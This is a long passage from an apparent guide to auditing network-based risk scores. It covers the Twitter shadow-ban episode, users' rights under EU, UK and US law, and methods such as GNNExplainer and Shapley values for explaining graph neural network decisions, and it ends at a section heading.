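Systems that score users need a label for "misinformation spreader". Researchers usually apply it to users when more than half of their posts are about false claims, a crude rule that includes people who post to debunk those claims. In *SMSD*, Siddique, Bewong and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 24,340 Twitter users who had discussed Covid-19 and labeled 8,420 of them spreaders. They then used a language model to sort the tweets into supporting, denying, questioning and neutral, and counted as spreaders only users whose supporting tweets outnumbered the denying and questioning ones. That left 5,795, or 31 percent fewer. The language model makes mistakes too, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

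An earlier detector, CounterSpread, had an F1 score of 0.78 on the crude labels and 0.51 on the new ones. An auditor who tested it only against the crude labels would have thought it much better than it was.

Network links make a score more likely to confuse users who correct false posts with users who spread them. In Siddique and colleagues' network, a reply or a mention connects two users, so someone who replies to false posts to correct them becomes linked to the people who wrote them. Before trusting such a score, an auditor should sample the flagged users and read their posts.

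### The accounts that Twitter dropped from search

In July 2018 Vice News reported that some American politicians didn't appear in the suggestions on Twitter's search box, even when somebody typed their names. Republicans accused Twitter of "shadow banning", or hiding people without telling them. On 5 September Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, appeared before a committee of the House of Representatives.

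In his *Opening Statement to the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2018), Dorsey said that Twitter's algorithms had been "unfairly filtering 600,000 accounts", including some members of Congress, from search suggestions and latest results. He said the cause was a criterion based on the behaviour of the accounts' followers, which Twitter had decided was unfair and had corrected.

The written testimony he submitted for the same hearing, *Testimony of Jack Dorsey* (Dorsey, 2018), attributes the fault to "behavioral signals within search". It doesn't mention followers in its account of the fault, so anyone who read only this version would not learn that Twitter had judged people by their followers. It says that the fault affected only the suggestions and that Twitter resolved it within 24 hours of identifying it. It describes the filtering of the latest results as a separate change, which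 Twitter had reversed because it wanted more precision, and doesn't say how many accounts that change affected.

Neither version explains which behaviour counted or how many badly behaved followers were too many, and neither mentions notifying the owners of the 600,000 accounts. According to the Associated Press's *Twitter CEO says ‘shadow ban’ not impartial* (2018), Dorsey agreed under questioning that the impact along party lines "was not impartial".

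Twitter's policy director, Carlos Monje, gave figures seven months later in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. *Testimony of Carlos Monje* (Monje, 2019) reports that 53 of the 600,000 accounts belonged to US politicians and emphasizes that this is 0.00883 percent. Ten belonged to Republican members of Congress and the rest to campaigns and candidates from across the political spectrum, which implies that no sitting Democrat was affected. The percentage shows how few of the hidden accounts belonged to politicians, but not whether the fault affected the parties equally. About 54 percent of members of Congress were Republicans. If each member had been equally likely to be affected, the chance that all ten would be Republicans is 0.54 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 500.

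That doesn't show that Twitter targeted Republicans. Members of one party share followers, so a few thousand accounts that the system rated as untrustworthy could have pulled down several members at once. As in the example of the two districts, a rule can produce a gap between groups without using any information about them.

Twitter offered two weak pieces of evidence that no harm was done. The first is that the affected members' follower counts "spiked", but a national controversy about them would explain that, and the spike is not evidence about the other accounts. The second is a comparison of how often people viewed tweets by Democrats and Republicans, which found no significant difference after adjusting for followers. But the comparison covered 23 July to 13 August, mostly after the repair, and measured views of tweets, not appearances in search suggestions.

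### What an audit could have measured beforehand

Suppose that Ana's four neighbours are her followers on a platform, and that the platform hides any account scoring 0.5 or more under the rule used to score her. Her score is 0.53, so the platform stops suggesting her account. Her links to her followers fail on both choice and escape, the questions that applied to a borrower's links, because she didn't choose her followers and can only remove them one at a time, if she learns which ones raise her score.

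Twitter could have run the new criterion for a week without hiding anyone and looked at the list it produced. Several checks on that list would have been cheap:

- its length, since 600,000 accounts is a large number for a minor adjustment;
- the names on it that belong to public figures, 53 of them American politicians;
- the share of its flags that are link-dependent;
- the rates for accounts of similar size and conduct in different parties, countries and languages;
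- a blind review of a random sample, to see whether the accounts themselves are abusive.

An audit should also test whether attackers can raise someone's score, since anyone can follow an account. Monti and colleagues conjectured that attackers would struggle to fool a network-based detector because no single user controls how a story spreads, but this doesn't protect a score based on followers. If Ana had 100 unflagged followers, an attacker would need 234 flagged accounts to follow her. Then 234 of her 334 followers would be flagged, and her score would be just past 0.5. An operator can measure how many flagged followers it would take for real accounts. If the number is low, attackers could use the criterion to silence people.

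Outsiders could also have found part of the problem. In an afternoon, they could have typed the name of every member of Congress into the search box and noted who was missing, which is roughly how the story came out. But this test can't show why an account is missing.

### Penalties for linked accounts

Platforms also act on accounts that appear to share an owner, usually to stop ban evasion, in which a suspended user opens a new account. According to Monje's testimony, Twitter's automated system mistakenly suspended @UnplannedMovie, a film's account, for ban evasion. Staff restored it once they learned that it wasn't "intended for similar violative activity". That wording suggests that the system correctly linked the account to a suspended one but was wrong to treat it as ban evasion.

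The link can also be false. If C's account had been suspended, a system that matches devices might mistake Ana's account for C's replacement account, because both used the phone Ana sold. The registration dates would show the error, since a replacement account can't be older than the suspension.

Other systems infer links from similar behavior. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) mentions a graph neural network that connects users who share similar content to find coordinated campaigns. Members of the same union or fan club also share similar content, so an auditor should include real groups like these in the test cases.

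### What X has disclosed

Twitter, now called X, has since published parts of its code. Its earlier repository includes Tweepcred, which uses PageRank to calculate each user's reputation. X's release notes for a May 2026 version list mutual follows among the inputs to the main feed. On 13 August 2026 the company added code that affects the visibility of posts, along with a tool that shows people the labels on their accounts and posts. X is testing the tool on a random group of accounts that are at least a year old, according to Social Media Today, and that have at least ten posts in the previous month, according to Roboin Blog (2026).

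Clayton Bax read the part of the code that deals with coordinated spam in replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, his account of it, sets out several rules that depend on other people:

- The system doesn't examine replies under posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers.
- It discards a finding unless it has flagged at least two posts in the thread, including the newest reply.
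- It also discards the finding if the author of the original post has already replied to the suspected account.
- It skips replies from government accounts and from accounts marked "high_page_rank_v2".

The first three are sensible precautions, though the second means that a reply can lose its audience because of another post in the thread. The last rule is probably the reverse of the 2018 criterion. If the mark comes from a PageRank score, having the right followers now protects an account. Bax treats the connection to Tweepcred as an inference from the name, and X hasn't confirmed it.

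When the system finds spam, it sets the reply's ranking score to zero and applies a label. In some threads, a protected account can get the zero score without the label, so a tool that shows only labels would show the account's owner nothing. Bax hadn't seen the tool's output, and only X knows how often this happens.

Auditors also can't establish from published code what the live system does. X withheld the instructions it gives the language model, to make the system harder to game, and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* points out that nobody outside X can check the code against the version in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted about the 2023 release that the weights in ranking formulas also change often. The code is a good source of hypotheses about which links count, but auditors need the platform's records to test them.

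### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives users three relevant rights in addition to those in data protection law. Article 17 entitles them to a clear and specific statement of reasons when a platform restricts their content or account. Article 20 gives them at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but the platform doesn't have to follow that body's decision.

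These rights cover reduced visibility. Article 17 applies to demotion, and Recital 55 of the law mentions shadow banning. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam held that X had breached Article 17 by restricting the visibility of a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, without a proper explanation.

Article 17 applies only when a platform acts because it considers something illegal or against its terms. A platform could argue that a follower criterion is only a judgment about quality or relevance, so it owes nobody a statement. The article also excludes deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform that wrongly classes someone as a commercial spammer may send no notice. Outside the European Union, users mostly depend on what platforms choose to disclose. In 2023, X began telling some account holders that a label might limit their reach and that they could appeal, but how the appeal worked was unclear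 (Fortune, 2023).

The statement must include the facts and circumstances behind the decision, and say whether the platform used automated means. If Ana's followers raised her score above the threshold, they are surely among those facts, but the article doesn't mention connections explicitly. The form for the European Commission's public database of these statements has no field for them either. When the database opened in 2023, the form had fields for the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground and the use of automation. A platform could mention connections only in the free-text description, where it can use one standard sentence for thousands of cases.

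An auditor with access to the model can check whether the platform tells users when their links led to a restriction by sampling such restrictions and reading the statements sent to those users. If a statement cites only the user's own conduct, the platform has left out the deciding fact, and any appeal will address the wrong reason.

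## What a scored person can legally demand

Outside social platforms, what a scored person can legally demand depends on where she lives, what the score is used to decide and how much a human is involved in the decision. Most of the rules are also designed for decisions based on facts about the person herself. If Ana receives a letter that mentions only "a risk assessment", an auditor needs to know what else the operator owes her, because any explanation must meet that standard.

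### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for this right: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person significantly. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

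An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) also requires the organisation to disclose, on request, whether it makes automated decisions, what they may lead to, and "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right is certain only for decisions that meet the three conditions. If an investigator reads Ana's file and reaches his own view, she can still ask for a copy of her data, including the score, but she may not be entitled to the reasoning behind the score.

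Much therefore depends on the meaning of "solely". European data protection authorities consider a decision still solely automated if a human merely approves the machine's output. An auditor can check whether officials do more than that by measuring how often they overrule the model and how long they spend on each file.

### When producing a score is itself a decision

Many scores come from a company that doesn't make the final decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and passes the result to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of the method, but withheld the inputs and weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

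In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Otherwise, the agency that calculated the score could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

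The ruling left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined the refusal, whether one of the exceptions applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for using it.

The same reasoning should apply to a company that sells fraud scores if its clients follow them closely. If a lender refuses 960 of every 1,000 applicants with a bad score, the score in effect determines the decision. The argument is much weaker if the lender refuses 300. The judgment sets no threshold, so the operator's records of what happened after each score are the best evidence.

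It is harder to say whether Article 22 covers benefit investigations. Most of the investigations that Udbetaling Danmark opened based on "Model abroad" left benefits unchanged, so the model did not determine their outcome. It is debatable whether an investigation alone affects someone "significantly". If it doesn't, Article 22 gives no rights to the people whose benefits stayed the same.

### What "meaningful information" has to contain

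A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score and other information it sent her indicated very good credit. She could not tell from this why the phone company had turned her down.

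The Viennese court that handled the dispute appointed an expert, who drew up a list of the minimum that CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her address or date of birth;
- the formula;
- the value that she received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value;
- other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

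In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let people understand which of their data the system used. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because few people could use either to contest a decision. A complicated model doesn't excuse the operator from giving an explanation. The Court added that it may be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

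It also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the score it had sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal. An auditor can check Ana's rule for the same kind of mismatch. If the operator told her that her own file and her neighbours counted equally, her score would be 0.475, which is below the threshold and can't explain a flag.

The suggestion about changed data leaves a loophole for relational models. The operator could truthfully tell Ana that she would have avoided the flag if her own risk had been below 0.125 instead of 0.2. That explanation is short and clear, and it describes a change in her data that would have changed the result. But it omits the 0.45 that came from B, C and D, and would lead her to try to improve a file that was already good.

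Ana has a reasonable argument that the GDPR entitles her to more. The Court asked for an explanation of the use of "his or her" personal data. B's flag is data about B, but the shared address is data about both of them, and the operator calculated the figure of 0.75 for flagged neighbours for Ana and used it to judge her. The Court treats data that an organisation generates about a person as that person's data. On this reading, an explanation that left out the 0.75 would not describe the procedure actually applied. The argument is harder to make for a graph neural network, which has no column for flagged neighbours, and the Court hasn't yet ruled on either kind of score.

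### When the reasons would expose somebody else

Telling Ana that three of her four neighbours have flags could reveal that her brother is under suspicion. The operator may also regard the links it looks for as a trade secret. The CJEU requires an organisation that believes the information contains other people's data or trade secrets to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out blanket exclusions, such as an Austrian law that as a rule denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

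The authority could often order a partial disclosure. Telling Ana that somebody used her old phone two months after she stopped would give her what she needs to dispute the link without naming C. No wording would hide D, her only brother in the data, so the authority would have to weigh his privacy against her need to know that a family tie affected her score.

This route protects neighbours well, but it is slow. In a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract, an Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 and sent the case back to Vienna.

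### The Hague judgment on SyRI

The GDPR is least clear when a human makes the final decision, and the Dutch case on SyRI approached that problem through human rights law. The SyRI system let Dutch authorities combine government records on people in a chosen area and produce risk reports on possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. A report could lead to an investigation but didn't itself stop anyone's benefit.

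Civil rights groups sued over SyRI, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and the law did not require anyone to tell people that they were the subject of a risk report. The court also noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and that without knowing the model nobody could check whether it reproduced prejudice about the people who lived there.

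The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, without needing to decide whether Article 22 applied. That helps people on lists like the Danish one, whom a system has selected but not yet penalised. But the ruling concerns what a law authorising such a system must contain. It didn't establish any form of explanation that individuals could demand, and a district court's ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries.

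### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding on public benefits and scoring people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list with examples, several of which match the models in this audit. The Commission consulted on the draft until July 2026, so details may change.

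| Use of the model | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit applications for a fraud check | Yes, even if a caseworker then decides |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud, as the main purpose | No |
| Detecting money laundering | No, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Pricing or assessing risk for life and health insurance | Yes, even with fraud detection built in |
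| Scoring companies only | No |

The first row is the most useful to people like Ana. The European Commission reasons that a flag exposes an application to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, and so influences access to the benefit. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. Annex III also exempts minor preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

The exception for financial fraud makes sense for a tool that spots forged payslips, but less sense for a network model that rejects applicants because of the people around them. Under the draft, a fraud detector stays outside the credit category even if a lender uses its output in a credit score. A lender could therefore move Ana's links into a separate fraud model and feed the result into its lending decision. Another passage of the draft treats connected components that together influence a decision as a single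 system, to prevent this kind of evasion. The final version would have to settle which passage prevails.

The law firm William Fry points out in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* that insurance systems used only for handling claims are not in the high-risk category. Annex III also doesn't list car and home insurance. A model like the one Óskarsdóttir and colleagues built to find fraudulent claims would therefore probably fall outside these rules.

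### Article 86 and the postponed duties

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system, not the firm that built it, must provide the explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

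Article 86 does not mention other people's data, but if three flagged neighbours accounted for most of Ana's score, they would very likely count as a main element of the decision.

A scored person may have to wait for some legal protections. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed duties include human oversight and telling people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

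The amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so an operator can reply that no system has that status yet. Until a court or regulator settles the point, Ana can request an explanation but shouldn't count on getting one.

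The European Parliament and Council kept a rule that exempts high-risk systems already in use before the start date unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. A bank that puts a credit model into service in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the duties for as long as it keeps the model. An auditor should therefore record the date the operator first used the system and every later change to it.

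According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the same amendment lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, even in systems that aren't high-risk. This removes one excuse for not having figures for each group. However, the amendment doesn't require organisations to check for bias, so Ana can't demand that they do.

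### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less human involvement than European law but is more specific about the reasons a lender must give. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

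Under the official commentary to the regulation, a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, because the applicant would be puzzled by its connection to creditworthiness. If Ana's lender had refused her because of defaults among her neighbours, it would have to tell her so, but it would not have to say which neighbours or explain how the factor counted against her. She would therefore not learn that one of her links was a phone she had sold.

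A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps the applicant trace the information behind a refusal. If a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If the information came from elsewhere, such as a phone company, she has 60 days to ask in writing what kind of information it was. Neither law entitles her to have a human reconsider the application.

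The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, explained in circulars in 2022 and 2023 how these duties apply to complex models. It took the position that a lender can't use a model so opaque that the lender can't give the specific reasons for a decision, and that ticking the nearest box on the sample form isn't enough if the real reason isn't listed. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue guidance only when necessary. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the regulation the circulars interpreted, so applicants and auditors are on firmer ground citing the regulation and its commentary than the circulars.

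### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with four new articles. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions automatically without meeting one of the EU GDPR's three exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. For any significant automated decision, the organisation must give the person information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

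A decision counts as automated if no human had a meaningful part in it, and organisations judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This helps Ana, because an official who sees only "0.53" has relied on profiling almost entirely. The Act doesn't specify that the information must mention other people. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling but don't have to follow it, so Ana's argument about the 0.75 is weaker in Britain. She can also complain to the organisation itself, which since June 2026 has had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

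### Private fraud flags and money-laundering secrecy

In Europe, people whom a private company suspects of fraud have the weakest protection. The fraud exception takes the model out of the AI Act's credit category, and an employee who reviews the flag can take the decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Consumer Credit Directive's right to a human explanation may not cover a fraud check either. Ana would be left with the right to see her own data, which a company can't restrict on its own. The GDPR allows restrictions for purposes such as fighting crime only through legislation that sets out their scope and safeguards.

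In money laundering cases, the law often forbids an explanation. A bank that suspects laundering must report it to the national financial intelligence unit. Under the EU's anti-money-laundering directive, it may not tell the customer that it has made a report or that an analysis is under way. The UK makes "tipping off" a customer in this way a criminal offence, and US law bars banks from revealing that they have filed a suspicious activity report. These bans make sense because a launderer who learned of the report could move the money.

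The same secrecy applies to a customer whose only fault was paying someone like E. Her bank may close her account without giving a reason she could dispute. But the bans protect only the report and the investigation, so a bank can correct a wrongly merged identity without mentioning either. An authority with access to the file can also examine the links in confidence, the method the CJEU prescribed for trade secrets.

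From July 2027, when the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation starts to apply, a human must be meaningfully involved if a bank uses automated processes to refuse or end a customer relationship. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, but these rights do not cover suspicious transaction reports.

### Rights by type of decision

The table gives the usual position in December 2026 for a private individual. National laws and contracts can add to it.

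| Decision | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: benefit stopped or reduced | Yes, under national law | Yes, though they may omit the model | Yes, if the decision was automated | Yes, to an appeal body or court |
| EU: selection for a benefit check | Often none | Uncertain until the AI Act duties apply | No clear right | Usually only against the later decision |
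| EU: consumer credit refused | Yes | Yes, on request, if automated | Yes, if automated | To the lender, then a regulator or court |
| EU: private fraud flag | Only if an automated decision follows | Same condition | Same condition | Data protection authority or court |
| UK: automated refusal of credit, or for suspected fraud | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes | To the organisation, then the regulator or court |
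| US: credit refused | Yes, normally within 30 days | Specific principal reasons | No | Dispute of credit bureau data, or a lawsuit |
| US: welfare benefit ended | Yes, in advance | Yes | Yes, at a hearing | Yes |
| Money-laundering report | Forbidden | Forbidden | No right | Very limited, because the person may never learn of it |

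## How explanation methods pick out the links behind a score

Before the operator can tell Ana which links led to her flag, it has to identify them. Under her scoring rule, this takes a minute of arithmetic, but a graph neural network (GNN) has thousands of learned weights, so the operator needs an explainer to work out which inputs mattered.

Many explainers are designed for tables and return a weight for each column. SHAP, the best known, would divide Ana's score into 0.08 for her own risk and 0.45 for the share of flagged neighbours. This is correct, but it doesn't give Ana anything to dispute. She needs to know that the operator counted C as her neighbour because of a phone she had sold.

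Bahi notes that explaining a GNN's result means identifying the nodes and links that mattered as well as the columns. Ana's flag could depend on a link (the record that she and C used the same device), on a neighbour's data (C's fraud flag) or on a pattern of links. If money goes from Ana to E, from E to somebody else and then back to Ana, the circle may be suspicious even though each payment looks ordinary. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) point out in *GNNExplainer* that a link may matter only because another path completes a loop, and that adding up separate weights for each link misses this.

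Some GNNs use attention weights to set how much each neighbour's data count in the average. Ying and colleagues object to treating these weights as explanations because a link keeps the same weight whichever person the network is scoring, although the link may be essential to one person's score and irrelevant to another's.

### Finding links that are enough to keep the flag

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the network, and a few columns of data, from which the model still reaches the same result. For a two-layer network it starts with everything within two links of Ana. Ying and colleagues define the best part as the one that maximises

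MI = H(Y) − H(Y | G, X)

Here Y is the model's prediction, G is the part of the network the explainer keeps, X is the data it keeps, and H measures uncertainty. H(Y) is fixed because the model is already trained, so the best choice of G and X is the one that leaves the prediction least uncertain.

Even ten links have 1,024 possible subsets, so GNNExplainer doesn't try them all. It gives each link a value between 0 and 1, multiplies the link by that value, and adjusts all the values together. The set of values is called a mask. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the version that most software minimises, which for Ana would be

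−log P(flagged | links × mask) + α × (sum of the mask) + β × (entropy of the mask)

The first term falls as the model's predicted probability of the flag rises. The second term penalizes each link kept, and the third penalizes values that aren't close to 0 or 1. The weights α and β set the size of these penalties. The explainer then drops the links with low values and returns the rest as a small network diagram. A second mask selects the columns in the same way.

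If Ana's score of 0.53 is the model's probability that she is a fraudster, setting E's mask value to 0 raises the score to 0.68 and lowers the first term from 0.63 to 0.39. The share of flagged neighbours is then 1 whether the mask keeps one, two or all three of the others, so the size penalty favours keeping only one, and B, C and D do equally well. Software often starts the mask at random values, so chance could decide whether the operator tells Ana about someone at her address, a stranger or her brother.

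GNNExplainer runs a new search for every person, typically for a hundred rounds or more, and its mask grows with the size of the person's neighbourhood. PGExplainer has the same objective but takes far less time per explanation, according to *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022).

### Measuring how the score responds to each link

Gradient methods treat each link as having a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the score would change if that weight rose slightly, which gives a positive or negative number for each link. Running the model forwards and backwards once produces all of these numbers, so this method needs the least computation. Occlusion, a related method, deletes one link, scores the person again and records the difference, so it needs one extra run per link.

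Deleting Ana's link to B lowers her score to 0.48, so that link's effect is 0.05, and the links to C and D have the same effect. Deleting her link to E raises the score to 0.68, so its effect is −0.15. This is the largest of the four effects in size, although E is the only neighbour who lowers her score. The four effects add up to zero, even though the links together contribute 0.45 to her score. Deleting the link to one flagged neighbour changes little because the other two remain. Both methods can rank Ana's links, but neither shows how much of her score comes from them.

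He and Mishne found that gradients also explain much of what GNNExplainer does. They proved that for a network with one linear layer, keeping exactly the links with positive gradients optimizes GNNExplainer's objective. In deeper networks, a link's mask value rises if its gradient stays positive as the link's weight goes from 0 to 1, and falls if the gradient stays negative.

He and Mishne compared GNNExplainer's masks with a plain list of the links with positive gradients. They used networks of 2,000 nodes, of which ten were red, ten blue and the rest grey, and a model had to decide whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. The masks and the list had an average similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical. On a harder task with a four-layer model, the similarity was 0.85. The argument that the two should match requires gradients to keep the same sign as the link's weight changes,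 and few changed sign in tests that classified nodes in real networks. He and Mishne also proved that gradients and occlusion give the same answer for linear networks if each layer has its own copy of the links.

An auditor who finds that GNNExplainer and a gradient method agree may therefore have run nearly the same test twice. The finding is limited because the proofs mostly cover linear models with two classes and consider one link at a time. Even so, anyone who offers agreement between explainers as evidence should show that the methods could have disagreed.

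The analysis also shows that GNNExplainer is biased against the person flagged. It gives the same value, near zero, to links that don't matter and to links that lowered the score. Ana's payments to E, the only neighbour with a clean record, would disappear from the diagram, and an investigator would see only reasons to suspect her. As a simple remedy, He and Mishne suggest running GNNExplainer again with the opposite result as its target. The second run would pick out E in Ana's case, so an operator that uses this method should show investigators both diagrams.

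### Dividing the score among the links

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In this case the players are Ana's links and the winnings are her score. Akkas (2024), in *GNNShap*, uses the standard formula:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other links, |S| is the number of links in that set, n is the total number of links, and f is the score when the model is given only the links in brackets. This is equivalent to adding the links one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in score when link i is added.

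E is equally likely to come first, second, third or last. Adding E leaves the share of flagged neighbours at 0 if E comes first, and lowers it from 1 to 1/2 if E comes second, to 2/3 if third, and to 3/4 if last. The average change is −0.271, and multiplying by the rule's weight of 0.6 gives −0.163. The same calculation gives 0.204 each for B, C and D.

| Method | B, C and D, each | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
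| Gradient | +0.038 | −0.113 | 0 |
| Occlusion | +0.050 | −0.150 | 0 |
| Shapley value | +0.204 | −0.163 | 0.45 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 0.45, the gap between Ana's score of 0.53 and the 0.08 she would have without links. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026), a physics paper that uses GNNShap, gives the general rule that Shapley values sum to the score with all links minus the score with none. Ana could easily misread C's value of 0.204 as the amount her score would fall without C, but it would fall by only 0.05.

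The drawback is that the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of links. Ana's four links have 16 subsets, but 30 links have about a billion, and a two-layer network can easily reach more than 30 links. GNNShap first discards links that can't affect the person's score, then calculates her score for a random sample of subsets of every size. Akkas reports that it is about ten times as fast as earlier Shapley methods for graphs, but gives no guarantee of how close the sampled values are to the true ones. An auditor can check the results by repeating the calculation with a fresh sample, and should distrust any ranking of links that changes.

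### Finding the fewest removals that change the decision

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the network that would have led to a different decision. The method minimises

loss = prediction term + β × number of links removed

The prediction term pushes the model away from its current decision and switches off once the decision changes. CF-GNNExplainer starts with every link in place and gives each one an adjustable value, as GNNExplainer does. In each round it deletes the links whose values have fallen below 0.5 and runs the original model on the rest. It records every set of deletions that changes the decision and returns the smallest. The user doesn't have to choose the size of the explanation beforehand. On artificial test networks the method removed fewer than three links on average. The work per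 round grows with the square of the number of nodes in the person's neighbourhood, so a round takes about four times as long for someone with twice as many.

For Ana, the answer is to remove the link to B, C or D. This is more useful than a list of weights because it identifies a record that could have changed the outcome. But the method returns only one of the three links, and an operator that reported only that one would hide two other records worth checking.

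CF-GNNExplainer also changes only links and leaves everybody's data alone, so it can never identify a mistaken flag on C as the reason for a score. If E is flagged too, clearing two flags would be enough, but deleting links would not help until all four were gone, because the share of flagged neighbours would stay at 1 as long as any link remained.

Most methods of this type only delete links, according to *ATEX-CF* (2026), which describes one that can also add them. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations with added links can be useful too. One more unflagged neighbour would lower Ana's score to 0.08 + 0.6 × 3/5 = 0.44, so "you would have passed if you had known one more person without a flag" is a valid counterfactual. This explanation may help an auditor see how the model treats people with few connections, but it doesn't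 show Ana any error in her records.

### Building models whose parts add up

An operator doesn't need a separate explainer if it chooses a model it can read directly, like Ana's rule. Statisticians have long used generalised additive models, which make a prediction by adding up separate curves, one for each column, that anybody can plot. *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (2024) extends the idea to networks.

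*FraudGNAM* (Lee and Kim, 2026) applies this approach to fraud. Its score is the sum of the effects of single columns, the effects of pairs of columns, the responses to several "spectral bands", and the combined effects of columns and bands. Low bands measure what a node's data have in common with its neighbours' data. High bands measure how they differ, which helps to catch a fraudster hiding among honest accounts.

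Lee and Kim compared FraudGNAM, a readable model, with SEC-GFD, the strongest black-box model in their tests, on seven fraud data sets. FraudGNAM had the higher AUC on five of them and did better in 14 of 21 comparisons across all measures. These results count against the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, so an operator that prefers a black box should have to show that it does better on the operator's own data.

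The explanation takes no extra computation because the parts are already in the score. But the parts are columns and spectral bands, not individual links. Ana might learn that her resemblance to her neighbours added 0.45, which is about as much as she would have learned from SHAP. Lee and Kim call the parts "individually auditable", which suits an auditor or a bank's model reviewer. Someone whose account the bank had frozen would learn little from a figure for a spectral band.

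*SEFraud* (2024) describes a different kind of self-explaining model, which the Chinese bank ICBC uses. The model learns masks over links and columns as part of the fraud detector, so it doesn't need a new search for each person. The masks highlight particular links, but they don't divide the score into amounts as an additive model does.

### xFraud at eBay

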